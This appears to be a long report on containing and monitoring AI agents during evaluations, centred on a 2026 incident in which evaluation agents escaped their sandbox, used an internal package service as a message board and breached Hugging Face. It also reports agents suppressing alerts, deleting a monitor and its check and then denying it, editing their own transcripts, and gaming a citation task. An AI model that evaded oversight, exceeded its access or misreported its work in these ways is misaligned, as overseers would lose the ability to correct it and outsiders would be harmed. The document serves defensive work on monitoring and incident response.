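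The operator also has a separate record of what the agent asked for. AISI's evaluation framework, Inspect, runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. Office security teams rarely have such a complete record of what employees told their computers to do. An evaluator can compare the commands with the traffic, much as the ROME team did, and look for connections that no command explains.

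Cyber evaluations are harder to monitor because the agent is supposed to attack computers. Irregular says that existing monitoring products flag most of an agent's legitimate attacks, and that models often try things nobody expected. Irregular's incidents also tended to happen after hundreds of steps, so a reviewer who read only the beginning of a transcript would have missed them. New models are even harder to monitor because nobody has a record of how they normally behave.

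Operators can avoid some of this noise by monitoring the edge of the simulated network separately from its interior. Scanning is normal inside the simulation, but an agent should almost never scan an address outside it. In a test without internet access, the operator needs only one rule at the edge, which is to raise an alert for any successful outside connection. OpenAI says that the Irregular tests in which OpenAI's models attacked a real site were meant to have no internet access. Irregular's logs were, as it says, a "highly suspicious haystack", but in those tests this rule could have revealed the problem without anyone searching them.

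### What traffic monitoring misses

Flow records can miss misuse of permitted sites. If GitHub is on the allow-list because agents download tools from it, a download and an attempt to deceive a project's maintainer both appear as encrypted connections to an approved destination. A gateway that decrypts requests can allow reading and refuse posting, which would have stopped most of what AISI's agents did on GitHub. But a gateway can also allow too much. Before the July incident, some OpenAI workloads could reach web content through a centrally controlled service. OpenAI later found in its investigation that agents had used this service in May 2026 to write to Hugging Face as well as read from it.

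Misbehaviour is harder to detect when agents act through shared internal services. Test machines need software packages, storage and other services from the operator's own network, and contact with them looks routine. OpenAI's agents used the internal package service to exchange messages, and later got past the network restrictions through it. A monitor at the outer edge records traffic as coming from the service, not from the agent that caused it. The operator can reduce this problem by giving each run its own credential and applying detection rules to internal connections as well.

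Small transfers are hard to notice. A message that persuades someone to run a malicious program may be only a few hundred bytes long, and a stolen password is even shorter. A volume threshold low enough to catch them would flag almost every run. To identify them, the operator has to know what the agent was trying to do, and traffic records rarely show that.

### Realism against containment

The argument about internet access is partly about which mistake is worse. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet, and a test without it may miss a danger that appears after release. OpenAI (2026), in its account of the two outside evaluations that went wrong, says AISI had allowed access for much the same reason. If a developer releases a model because its score understated the danger, the harm could reach far more people than a containment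 failure would, although those harmed by a containment failure are outsiders who never agreed to take part in the test.

Critics doubt that these tests needed so much access. NeuralTrust, a security company, points out that agents could technically solve both of AISI's cyber ranges without the open internet. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions were not necessary for the task either. Even so, a task that can be solved without the internet may be easier with it. But downloading tools requires only a few approved sites, so realism is a much stronger argument for allowing access to those sites than to the rest of the internet.

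Open internet access can also make a test less accurate. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found that agents were looking online for the solutions to their tasks. An agent that finds or steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do what the task was designed to measure, so its score may be too high. The usual worry about restricted access is that scores will be too low.

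Realism cannot justify the internet access in Irregular's affected tests, because Irregular did not intend the models to have it. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called keeping models off the internet during testing a matter of "basic control measures". In the same article, Fredrikson, the chief executive of the testing firm Gray Swan, suggested that evaluators may need new best practices even if they follow all the existing ones. CyberScoop similarly reports both criticism of the companies' sandbox design and experts' observation that models keep working at a command until they find a way round an obstacle. Both views can be right, because Irregular failed at a basic control, but correcting that failure would not have been enough to contain the agents at OpenAI.

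Operators have four main options.

| Access | What the agent can do | What the operator can monitor | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full internet access | Contact any site | Destinations, times and volumes, with few clear signs of misuse | The agent can harm anyone it can reach |
| Gateway with an allow-list | Use approved sites | Every request, including refused ones | The agent can misuse an approved site |
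| Stored copies of web pages | Search and read saved material | Requests to the store, and any attempt to go beyond it | Pages are out of date, and the store itself may have flaws |
| No access | Use only what is on the test network | Any outside connection, which is an alert in itself | The score may be too low, and the isolation may fail |

Stored copies of web pages are a good compromise for research tasks. The agent can look up how a piece of software works, but it cannot register an account or write to anybody. The collection must be fixed, because a service that fetches live pages on request is closer to a gateway and needs the same restrictions.

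For most cyber tests, stored pages and a small set of approved downloads should preserve most of the realism. Full internet access is easiest to justify when a test studies how an agent behaves towards real websites and their users. But that test is also the most likely to harm someone, and evaluators can simulate much of it.

### New controls at AISI and OpenAI

AISI had the basis for a stricter policy before July. Its sandboxing guidance, published in August 2025, divides isolation into three parts: tooling (which tools the model may use and whether it can execute code), host (whether it can escape to the computer running the sandbox) and network (which outside systems it can contact). Senior staff and technical leads are supposed to choose the level of each for every evaluation, with stronger isolation for more capable models and more dangerous tests. In the July test, host isolation held,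 but there was almost no network isolation.

After the incident, AISI stopped allowing internet access by default. Someone must now justify it for each evaluation, and AISI said it would build detailed network controls into its cyber ranges. It also decided that evaluators should assume a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and should limit in advance how far it could get. By 1 October, AISI had completed what it calls the first phase of this work, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The new default may matter as much as the network controls, because someone has to consider before each test why the agent needs the internet.

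The plan in OpenAI's August report goes further, restricting outbound traffic to a short list of approved destinations and barring high-risk workloads from the live internet, whether directly or through another service. These workloads may use only a store of cached pages, and only for tasks that need it. Gateways and separate firewalls enforce the limits, and other controls are meant to stop a compromised machine from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI also monitors approved connections for intrusions, data theft and unusual volume, which partly addresses the risk that permitted sites will be misused. Attempts to get round the restrictions trigger alerts even if they fail.

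On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it now conducts frontier training and most evaluations without live internet access. Its models practise searching and browsing in an "offline world" of web content that the company has already indexed and stored. Diario TI notes that the system still has some outside connections, because staff need them to run and monitor experiments. OpenAI intends to keep the policy until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not said what those safeguards would be. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) bases the policy on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Irregular apparently reached a similar conclusion after its own incidents. According to an unnamed source in Semafor, it cut off all internet access for the models it tests and will not restore it until it has a new process for containing them.

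Environments without internet access still need traffic monitoring. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company had its strongest models attack its own containment, and that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Outside evaluators have not verified all of OpenAI's fixes for these weaknesses, according to Diario TI. Monitoring is easier in an offline environment, since almost any unexpected connection is worth investigating.

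The gateway and its logs also need protection from the agent. If they are on the agent's machine, an agent that takes control of that machine may be able to switch off the network rules or alter the logs. *Airlock* (2026) proposes pairing each agent's virtual machine with a second one, which handles all of the agent's network and storage traffic and keeps credentials out of the agent's reach. Special hardware separates the two from each other and from the host computer. The network rules still apply if the agent takes over its own machine, and the audit record is designed to survive even if the second machine is compromised too. In tests, this slowed file operations and small network messages by less than 15%, but it cut network bandwidth by half or more. These slowdowns would have little effect on an agent that downloads a few tools and then spends hours typing commands.

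## What do monitors that read an agent's reasoning and actions add?

An operator who sees data leaving a test machine still has to find out what the agent was doing. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a case OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent had to name lakes above a certain size and cite a web page for its answer. The agent found the right lakes but couldn't provide the citation, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited the upload. A network flow record would show only an upload to a public website, which could be stolen data, a backup or a normal step in the task. The transcript would show that the agent lacked a citation and decided to create one.

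Other security alerts can be just as hard to interpret. At the time of its 19 July alert, OpenAI had no indication of a link to the intrusion at Hugging Face. It found evidence of a link the next day, after further investigation.

A chain-of-thought monitor automatically reads an agent's written reasoning, usually together with its actions. This works because current models reason in ordinary language before they act, and often state their intentions openly. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models planning to subvert a task wrote phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second language model could flag the misbehaviour from this reasoning.

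People cannot read all of this themselves. Investigators of the July incident found roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, according to Semafor. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take one person around 50 hours to read.

### Four automated layers and a person

By March 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 to monitor its internal coding agents. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* describes a background review process that looked for behaviour that tends to appear only in long, realistic sessions with tools. On 29 October, OpenAI described a much larger system, which uses little computing power on most activity and progressively more on suspicious cases.

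The first layer, which OpenAI calls layer 0, consists of activation probes. As a model processes each token, it computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold. Developers set the weights by training the probe on examples of acceptable and concerning behaviour. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. OpenAI tunes them to catch as many cases as possible, which also produces more false alarms.

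A probe may miss a kind of misbehaviour that was absent from its training examples. OpenAI is still studying this problem, and meanwhile sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. This sample will leave out most individual cases that the probes miss. If they missed the same kind of misbehaviour 14 times, the chance that the sample included at least one case would be about 50%, rising to 90% after 45 misses. Sampling can therefore eventually reveal a kind of misbehaviour that the probes miss, provided that the next layer detects it.

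Layer 1 is a reviewer model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls, with the same context the agent had when it acted. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, goes straight to this layer, as does reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) of the most advanced models. The reviewer checks this activity whenever the agent finishes a turn or summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI plans to add checks at least every 30 minutes, which matters for agents that work for hours without finishing a turn.

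If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigator agent at layer 2 reads the monitored agent's entire history. The investigator can look up the purpose of the evaluation, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. OpenAI has separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for events that may require someone to intervene, such as a sandbox escape, while the alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying.

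For sensitive work, layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. ROME's developers made much the same comparison by hand. OpenAI says the most urgent alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes.

| Layer | What it examines | Cost per case | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: probes | Internal activity | Very low | Anything flagged, plus 5% of the rest |
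| 1: reviewer model | Recent reasoning and tool calls | Moderate | Suspicious cases |
| 2: investigator agent | The agent's whole history | High | Cases that may need action or study |
| 3: automated investigation | Transcript, network logs and other records | High | Alerts for a person |
| Human responder | The alert and its evidence | Staff time | A decision to stop the run or let it continue |

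Using probes to choose which transcripts a reviewer model reads can save a lot of compute. In an invented example, a probe uses 1 unit of compute per transcript and the reviewer uses 100. If the probes flag 10% of transcripts, and the reviewer reads those plus 5% of the rest, it reads 14.5% of the total. Average compute per transcript falls from 100 units to 15.5. But each layer can miss real cases. If the probes catch 95% of misbehaviour, and the reviewer and investigator each catch 90% of what reaches them, the system catches about 77%. Sending the riskiest activity directly to the reviewer removes the chance that the probes will miss it.

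OpenAI has not said what each layer costs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports a 20% increase in computing costs during development, which a small evaluation firm might find hard to afford.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published similar designs, in which probes pass suspicious cases to a language model. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers, notes that both systems are meant to detect people misusing a model, and that neither addresses the possibility that a model could learn during training to evade the probes. The forum post *Rogue AI agents* argues that finding a meaningful signal inside a model does not prove that a probe improves safety more than simpler checks on behaviour. An evaluator with a limited budget should probably start with a reviewer model, since outside evaluators often can't access a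 commercial model's activations, which probes need.

In July, OpenAI already had monitors for misbehaviour, but it was not running them on the cyber evaluations in which the Hugging Face incident began, where it was asking agents to attack computers. It now monitors every evaluation and reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Outside evaluators cannot rely on this system to protect them, so they still need their own monitors and someone to answer the alerts. OpenAI runs a version for external users of its models that are most dangerous in cybersecurity, which can pause a conversation or alert a business customer. But this version doesn't routinely refer cases to OpenAI's staff, and it covers only one of the two interfaces that outside developers commonly use.

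### A replay and a real escape

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the July agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors running. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In July, the alert that started OpenAI's investigation came about eight days after the breach.

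The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI believes the warning would have given its responders time to interrupt the agents well before they reached external services. That is plausible, but the replay could test only when the alert would go out, not how staff would have responded. OpenAI says false alarms prevent it from paging staff around the clock for every workload, so it does this only for training of its most advanced models. Pages for most other activity, apparently including evaluations, go out during working hours, and OpenAI has switched them off for internal Codex use. An evaluation alert on a Friday night might therefore wait until Monday, after the 30 hours had passed.

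The September training run that reached the internet is better evidence, because it was a real incident that OpenAI had not prepared for. According to Business Today, a person began reviewing the monitors' 15-minute warning three minutes after it arrived, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its most advanced models to strengthen containment. By comparison, AISI took about three days to notice its agents' behaviour. But the September run was in the only category whose alerts can page staff at any hour, so incidents during evaluations may not get a three-minute response.

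OpenAI ran the replay itself, and no outside organisation has published a validation. OpenAI also knew what had happened in July. It assesses its monitors using recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, so it may have adjusted them to the same behaviour it then tested them on. A stronger test would mix an incident that nobody had used to develop the monitors into thousands of ordinary runs.

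Such a test would also measure the share of misbehaving runs that the monitors catch and the share of harmless runs that they flag, neither of which OpenAI's description gives. The September detection doesn't provide either figure, because nobody knows how many similar events the monitors missed. The restrictions on paging suggest that false alarms are a considerable burden, but they don't show how often false alarms occur. An evaluator that wants to adopt the design will have to measure both shares on its own tests.

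In the one comparison it has published, OpenAI reported, without figures, that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on the related models GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of this advantage came from optimising the monitoring instructions for Sol, so the comparison can't show how much detection depends on the choice of model.

### What outside reviewers found

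METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, examined an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who had access to OpenAI's code, documents and some of its technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found a weakness that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitor, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents.

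Monitors can also miss activity that an agent makes no effort to hide. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that the reviewers estimated OpenAI's monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of the activity of internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. Within the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor, about 10% may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitor ran only when an agent returned control to its user, and did not check the points at which the agent summarised its work, so a long run could continue for hours without review. Incomplete coverage reduces the share of all misbehaviour that a monitor catches. If it reads 75% of the activity and catches 90% of the misbehaviour it reads, it catches only about 68% of the total.

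The review covered the system as of 21 July, before most of the expansion. METR's summary originally included OpenAI's statement that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. METR amended the summary on 29 October, and OpenAI now says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one. The reviewers have not verified the fixes. OpenAI received the full 61-page report and had the right to remove sensitive information from the public summary.

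### Will the reasoning stay readable?

Monitorability is OpenAI's term for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. Newer models may be less monitorable. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to Smartmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*. In October, OpenAI added that Astra and other advanced models had gained more control over what their reasoning reveals.

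Training can make a model's reasoning less useful to monitors. Suppose a model earns a reward for passing a software test and discovers that it can pass by tampering with the test. If the developer deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions tampering, the model can avoid the penalty by stopping, or it can keep tampering without mentioning it and still earn the reward. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising such reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent.

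When monitors flag a training sample, OpenAI leaves its reward unchanged and keeps it in the training data. This removes the model's direct incentive to hide its intentions, but a weaker one may remain. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company uses the flags to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a training run. A developer who keeps changing the training until the flags disappear could end up with a model that conceals its intentions, even without penalising any individual thought.

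Monitoring does not depend entirely on an agent's reasoning. AISI's agent could have left its plan to deceive the GitHub maintainers out of its reasoning, but it still had to create the accounts and write the messages, and its tool calls would have recorded both. Actions alone may take longer to interpret, however. Reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent sends its first message, whereas creating one account may look harmless until a second account starts endorsing the first.

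Readable reasoning can also be wrong, as it was when Mythos 5 claimed that its targets were simulated. A reviewer model needs an independent way to check claims like this, such as a list of the addresses in the test.

A monitor also reads text that the agent wrote, so the agent might try to influence it. Commenters on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a forum post about OpenAI's earlier monitor, discussed an agent that tried to give instructions to the automated process that kept prompting it. One commenter thought the agent was probably repeating patterns from its training data, because the instructions were unlikely to stop the process. Even so, developers should test whether similar text can mislead a monitor.

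### The October cases

According to *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026), two OpenAI agents weakened monitoring during internal coding work on 3 and 6 October 2026. Neither was under evaluation, and OpenAI listed no affected outside parties.

In the first case, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from employees' comments on Slack, a workplace chat service, and told it not to post anything there. Much later in the conversation, while repairing part of the system, the agent had to decide whether the ban covered automatic safety alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) says the agent first decided that the alerts were allowed. A subagent (a second agent to which it had delegated work) agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then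 changed its mind and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them.

Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent was adapting a program to match a reference version that had no monitor. Another agent had told it never to disable monitoring, but it took its task as permission to do so. It removed the monitor and the test that checked for one. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said no.

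OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and its systems did not stop either run automatically. OpenAI also disclosed several other cases in which agents had launched new programs with monitoring switched off. It could still monitor the original agents, but not the programs they had launched.

OpenAI says it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation". The agents may have followed their instructions too literally, or they may tend to avoid monitoring in particular. Excessive literalness fits the first case fairly well, since the agent had a real instruction not to send messages, but it does not explain the false answer in the second. OpenAI plans to test for a tendency to avoid monitoring by building paired evaluations, rerunning the agents from the same point and examining their internal activity. Until those results are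 available, an operator should not treat an agent's own report as evidence that monitoring is on.

### Keeping the monitor out of reach

The operator can protect the monitor without knowing why the agents acted as they did. An agent should not be able to change the monitor's alerts, the list of people who receive them or the logs they depend on. Smartmania reports that internal Codex monitoring runs in the service that handles the model's requests, which already meets part of this requirement. Monitoring was easier to omit from evaluations because OpenAI did not require it for weaker models, so the software had to be able to run without it.

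Logs also need protection from the agents they record. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that in July, OpenAI's agents found ways to "spoof, edit or delete" their own transcripts. A reviewer model cannot find misbehaviour that an agent has removed from the transcript. The service that passes messages between the model and its tools should therefore write the transcript and store it where the agent has no permission to change it.

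A separate system should block any run that doesn't have a working monitor from starting, including runs that an agent launches. OpenAI similarly plans to require a documented safety argument about monitoring for every category of work, and to automatically terminate any workload that doesn't meet this requirement. Regular test alerts would also help, because the lack of alerts after the change on 3 October could otherwise look like good behaviour.

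Adding a second agent is not enough to make oversight independent. In the first October case, the subagent correctly objected, then carried out the change when the main agent insisted. In the second, both the main agent and its subagent interpreted the same loose wording as permission to drop the monitor. A monitor should take its rules from the operator and have no duty to help the agent finish its task. Using a model from another developer might also reduce shared mistakes, but it would give that developer access to sensitive transcripts.

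### Flagging and blocking

OpenAI's layered monitor mostly works asynchronously, so the agent continues while other models review what it has done. A warning after 15 minutes can stop an attack that takes hours, but it comes too late to recall a message sent to a stranger or a malicious package that somebody has already downloaded. A reviewer can prevent those only by examining and approving the proposed action before the tool runs.

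Blocking slows the agent down. If each check took five seconds, a run with 1,000 actions would take about 83 minutes longer. That would be tolerable in the day-long runs that AISI reports, but a burden in short ones. Wrongly blocked actions are a greater problem for an evaluation, because they can lower the score or make the agent change its approach. OpenAI notes that blocking also limits what researchers can learn about how a model would act without the safeguard.

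A reviewer that can block actions can also miss some it should stop. OpenAI already required one, called Auto-Review, for all internal Codex use, and expected it to stop attempts to bypass security measures. It apparently let both October changes through. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has since specifically instructed it to detect and block attempts to disable misbehaviour monitoring.

Evaluators can limit the disruption by requiring approval only for actions that could affect someone outside the test or weaken the monitoring. In a cyber evaluation, the agent could scan and attack the simulated network without waiting for each action to be reviewed, but it would need approval before messaging a real person or publishing code. To see what the agent would do next, researchers can return a simulated reply and let the run continue.

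## Why can an alert fail to stop an incident?

An alert can stop an incident only if someone works out what it means, decides how serious it is and tells the people who can end the run. OpenAI went wrong at each of these steps in the summer of 2026. Its staff saw signs of trouble three times before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and each time the agents were able to carry on or soon start again.

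The break-in happened during ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's agents got past their network restrictions, reached the internet and used credentials they found there to enter Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 production servers, obtained more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

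### Eight weeks of warnings

The behaviour began in training. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note for other agents in the internal service that supplied their software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the package service became a message board. OpenAI had not intended these agents to communicate. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not named the team or explained what it did with the observation.

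On 27 June, a security tool reported a port sweep inside the research network, meaning that something was checking many machines for services that would answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The responders apparently did not notice that the agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before.

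The agents kept that access for more than a week and used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders restoring it found an administrator-level compromise and opened a security incident. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, the agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

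At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the security tool flagged unusual identity-related calls, and this alert led to the discovery. Responders linked the calls to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI machine and the same outside account in its investigation.

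The last column of the table gives times measured from 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data to the agents.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did | Time from the first disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Nothing that stopped the activity | About 46 days before |
| 27 June | Scanning inside the research network | Let the run continue | 14 days before |
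| 5 July | An outage, then a compromised package service | Repaired the service and resumed evaluations | 5 days before |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls | Investigated, then stopped ExploitGym | 8 days after |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face and made the link | 9 days after |

The security tool's alert on 19 July came 22 days after its June alert, and eight days and seven hours after the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data. By then the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for nearly six days, so even a perfect response to the July alert could not have protected Hugging Face. Only the three earlier warnings gave OpenAI a chance to prevent the intrusion.

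These dates also show that time to detection is an incomplete measure. An internal team noticed the message board about two weeks after the first note, which seems fairly prompt for behaviour nobody had seen before, but the agents were still using such a board in July. An operator should also measure the time from the first warning to an effective stop, which here was nearly eight weeks.

### What Hugging Face noticed

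Hugging Face had no transcripts and did not know that anyone was running an evaluation. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring system uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in security records. The system flagged the intrusion by correlating several signals, which can work even when each signal is weak. An unfamiliar program on one server may be a software update, and a credential on a new machine may belong to an engineer who has changed laptops. If both appear within an hour on connected machines, along with a new administrator account, an intrusion becomes a much better explanation.

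In ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf recalls that the company's security team saw many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy. The team soon concluded from their number and unusual pattern that this was not an ordinary human attacker.

Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on Monday 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It closed the weaknesses that had let the intruder in, removed its foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The last action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC that day, according to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). By then, the agents had been getting data out of its systems for about 58 hours.

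That is much faster than OpenAI, but it still gave the agents a whole weekend. In a post dated Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face says it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so this was probably on the Monday. It says it has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week. This suggests that its systems may have recorded signs of the attack that weekend without anyone acting on them.

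The post of 16 July described an autonomous agent system, apparently built on software for security research, but Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. Hugging Face itself was considering more ordinary explanations, such as an attacker using a freely available model or a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed. OpenAI also had little precedent for suspecting itself. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on the day OpenAI found its own link to the breach, called it one of the first documented cases of an agent driving a cyberattack.

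Still, few organisations were running large numbers of hacking agents at the time, and OpenAI was one of them. When someone reports an unexplained attack by agents, a developer in that position could search its own network records for the victim's name, which takes little effort. OpenAI's records might have shown only traffic to the package service, but even that would have been a reason to look more closely.

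### Who discovered the intrusion?

OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility on 21 July and said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". It also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems. Press accounts of the technical report that followed in August emphasised OpenAI's failures instead. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, and judges its monitoring inadequate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) begins with the signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

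OpenAI's statement is accurate only in a narrow sense. Its staff did notice strange behaviour on its network, but by then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to the technical report, this behaviour "did not contribute to" the chain of events at Hugging Face. OpenAI found the earlier intrusion because its responders looked through the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised the credentials. If the agents had become less active after 13 July, OpenAI might have had no alert to investigate. Hugging Face would then have had to trace the attack to OpenAI from the machine name in its own evidence.

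OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should" have. "Should" is the better word, at least for 27 June. The responders already knew that agents from an evaluation were scanning the research network, exchanging messages and using a shared service to move around, and lacked only a reason to treat this as an emergency.

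### Separate teams, separate clues

Different groups at OpenAI held different parts of the evidence. The internal team knew in May that agents were communicating and reaching the internet. The on-call responders knew in June about the scanning and the message board. In July, the people restoring the package service knew that someone had taken control of it. Anyone who had all three parts would have seen that the agents cooperated across separate runs, had reached the internet before and now had administrator access to an internet-connected service.

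OpenAI explains that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it may require specialists in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of model training. That is true but doesn't fully explain what happened, because information was getting lost within security work as well as between security staff and researchers. The June responders were handling a security alert and had already identified the message board, but eight days later the leaders of another security response did not know it existed.

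The division between security staff and researchers also affected the repair. OpenAI's security team worked out how the intruder got in, closed the flaw and reported it to the software's developer. A researcher would also have asked why agents with separate tasks were working together, and whether they would do it again. They were likely to, because while agents had the message board and unintended internet access, OpenAI was training the model that later led the attack. Rebuilding the service deleted the messages but did not change the model's behaviour.

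An operator can reduce this problem by keeping one record for each evaluation and model, where every team enters anything unusual. A responder who opens the record on 27 June would see the note from May. The record needs an owner who reads it, since a list of old alerts is easy to ignore. Hugging Face's monitoring system did something similar when it automatically combined signals from different machines, but those signals spanned days, and OpenAI would have had to combine signals over weeks.

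### When hacking is the task

The June responders could explain the port sweep as a hacking evaluation, but that explanation only identifies the agent. A responder still has to check whether the agent's task allowed it to scan those machines. In most ordinary companies, an explanation like theirs would close the case, because the main question about a port sweep is whether an intruder is responsible.

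No part of the task permitted the action on 27 June, because the research network was not the target of the test and ExploitGym's tasks do not call for exploring the operator's own infrastructure. It would help to ask whoever clears such an alert to name the part of the task that permits the action.

OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons, so this explanation is a reconstruction. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The staff may have misread the scanning as part of the test. Or they may have recognised it as a breach but thought it harmless because they believed the network was sealed. Better task descriptions would help prevent a misreading. Mistaken trust in the sandbox calls for a rule that any breach of scope stops the run, even if the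 sandbox seems secure.

Task difficulty is another useful clue for deciding which alert to investigate first. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Agents on the unsolved tasks had little chance of succeeding by the intended route, which gave them a reason to look for others, and some had a very large allowance for reasoning, which gave them time to do so. If two alerts arrive together, the one from an agent stuck on an unsolved task should probably come first.

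### No rule for stopping

On 27 June, the decision depended on the judgement of whoever was on call. In its August plan, OpenAI promises to define which behaviours require escalation (passing the matter to someone with more authority), which teams must take part, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. The company already had a general response plan for AI safety incidents. But after the incident it was still working out when misaligned behaviour should trigger a response and who could make the decisions, so staff in June presumably had no clear rules to follow.

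Without a rule for when to stop a run, the person on call has to weigh an immediate disruption that colleagues will notice against letting the run continue, which usually does no harm because most alerts are false. Even a careful person may get used to letting runs continue, particularly if the company is in a hurry.

There is some evidence that OpenAI was under pressure to release models quickly. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of models during testing. The employees said the executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Marcus is a longstanding critic of the company, but the newspaper had seen the messages. *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, from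 Tom's Hardware, reports that David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency before leaving, also describes a company that fixes problems only once they emerge. The repair of 5 July fits that description quite well. Neither account shows that pressure to release models influenced the staff on 27 June.

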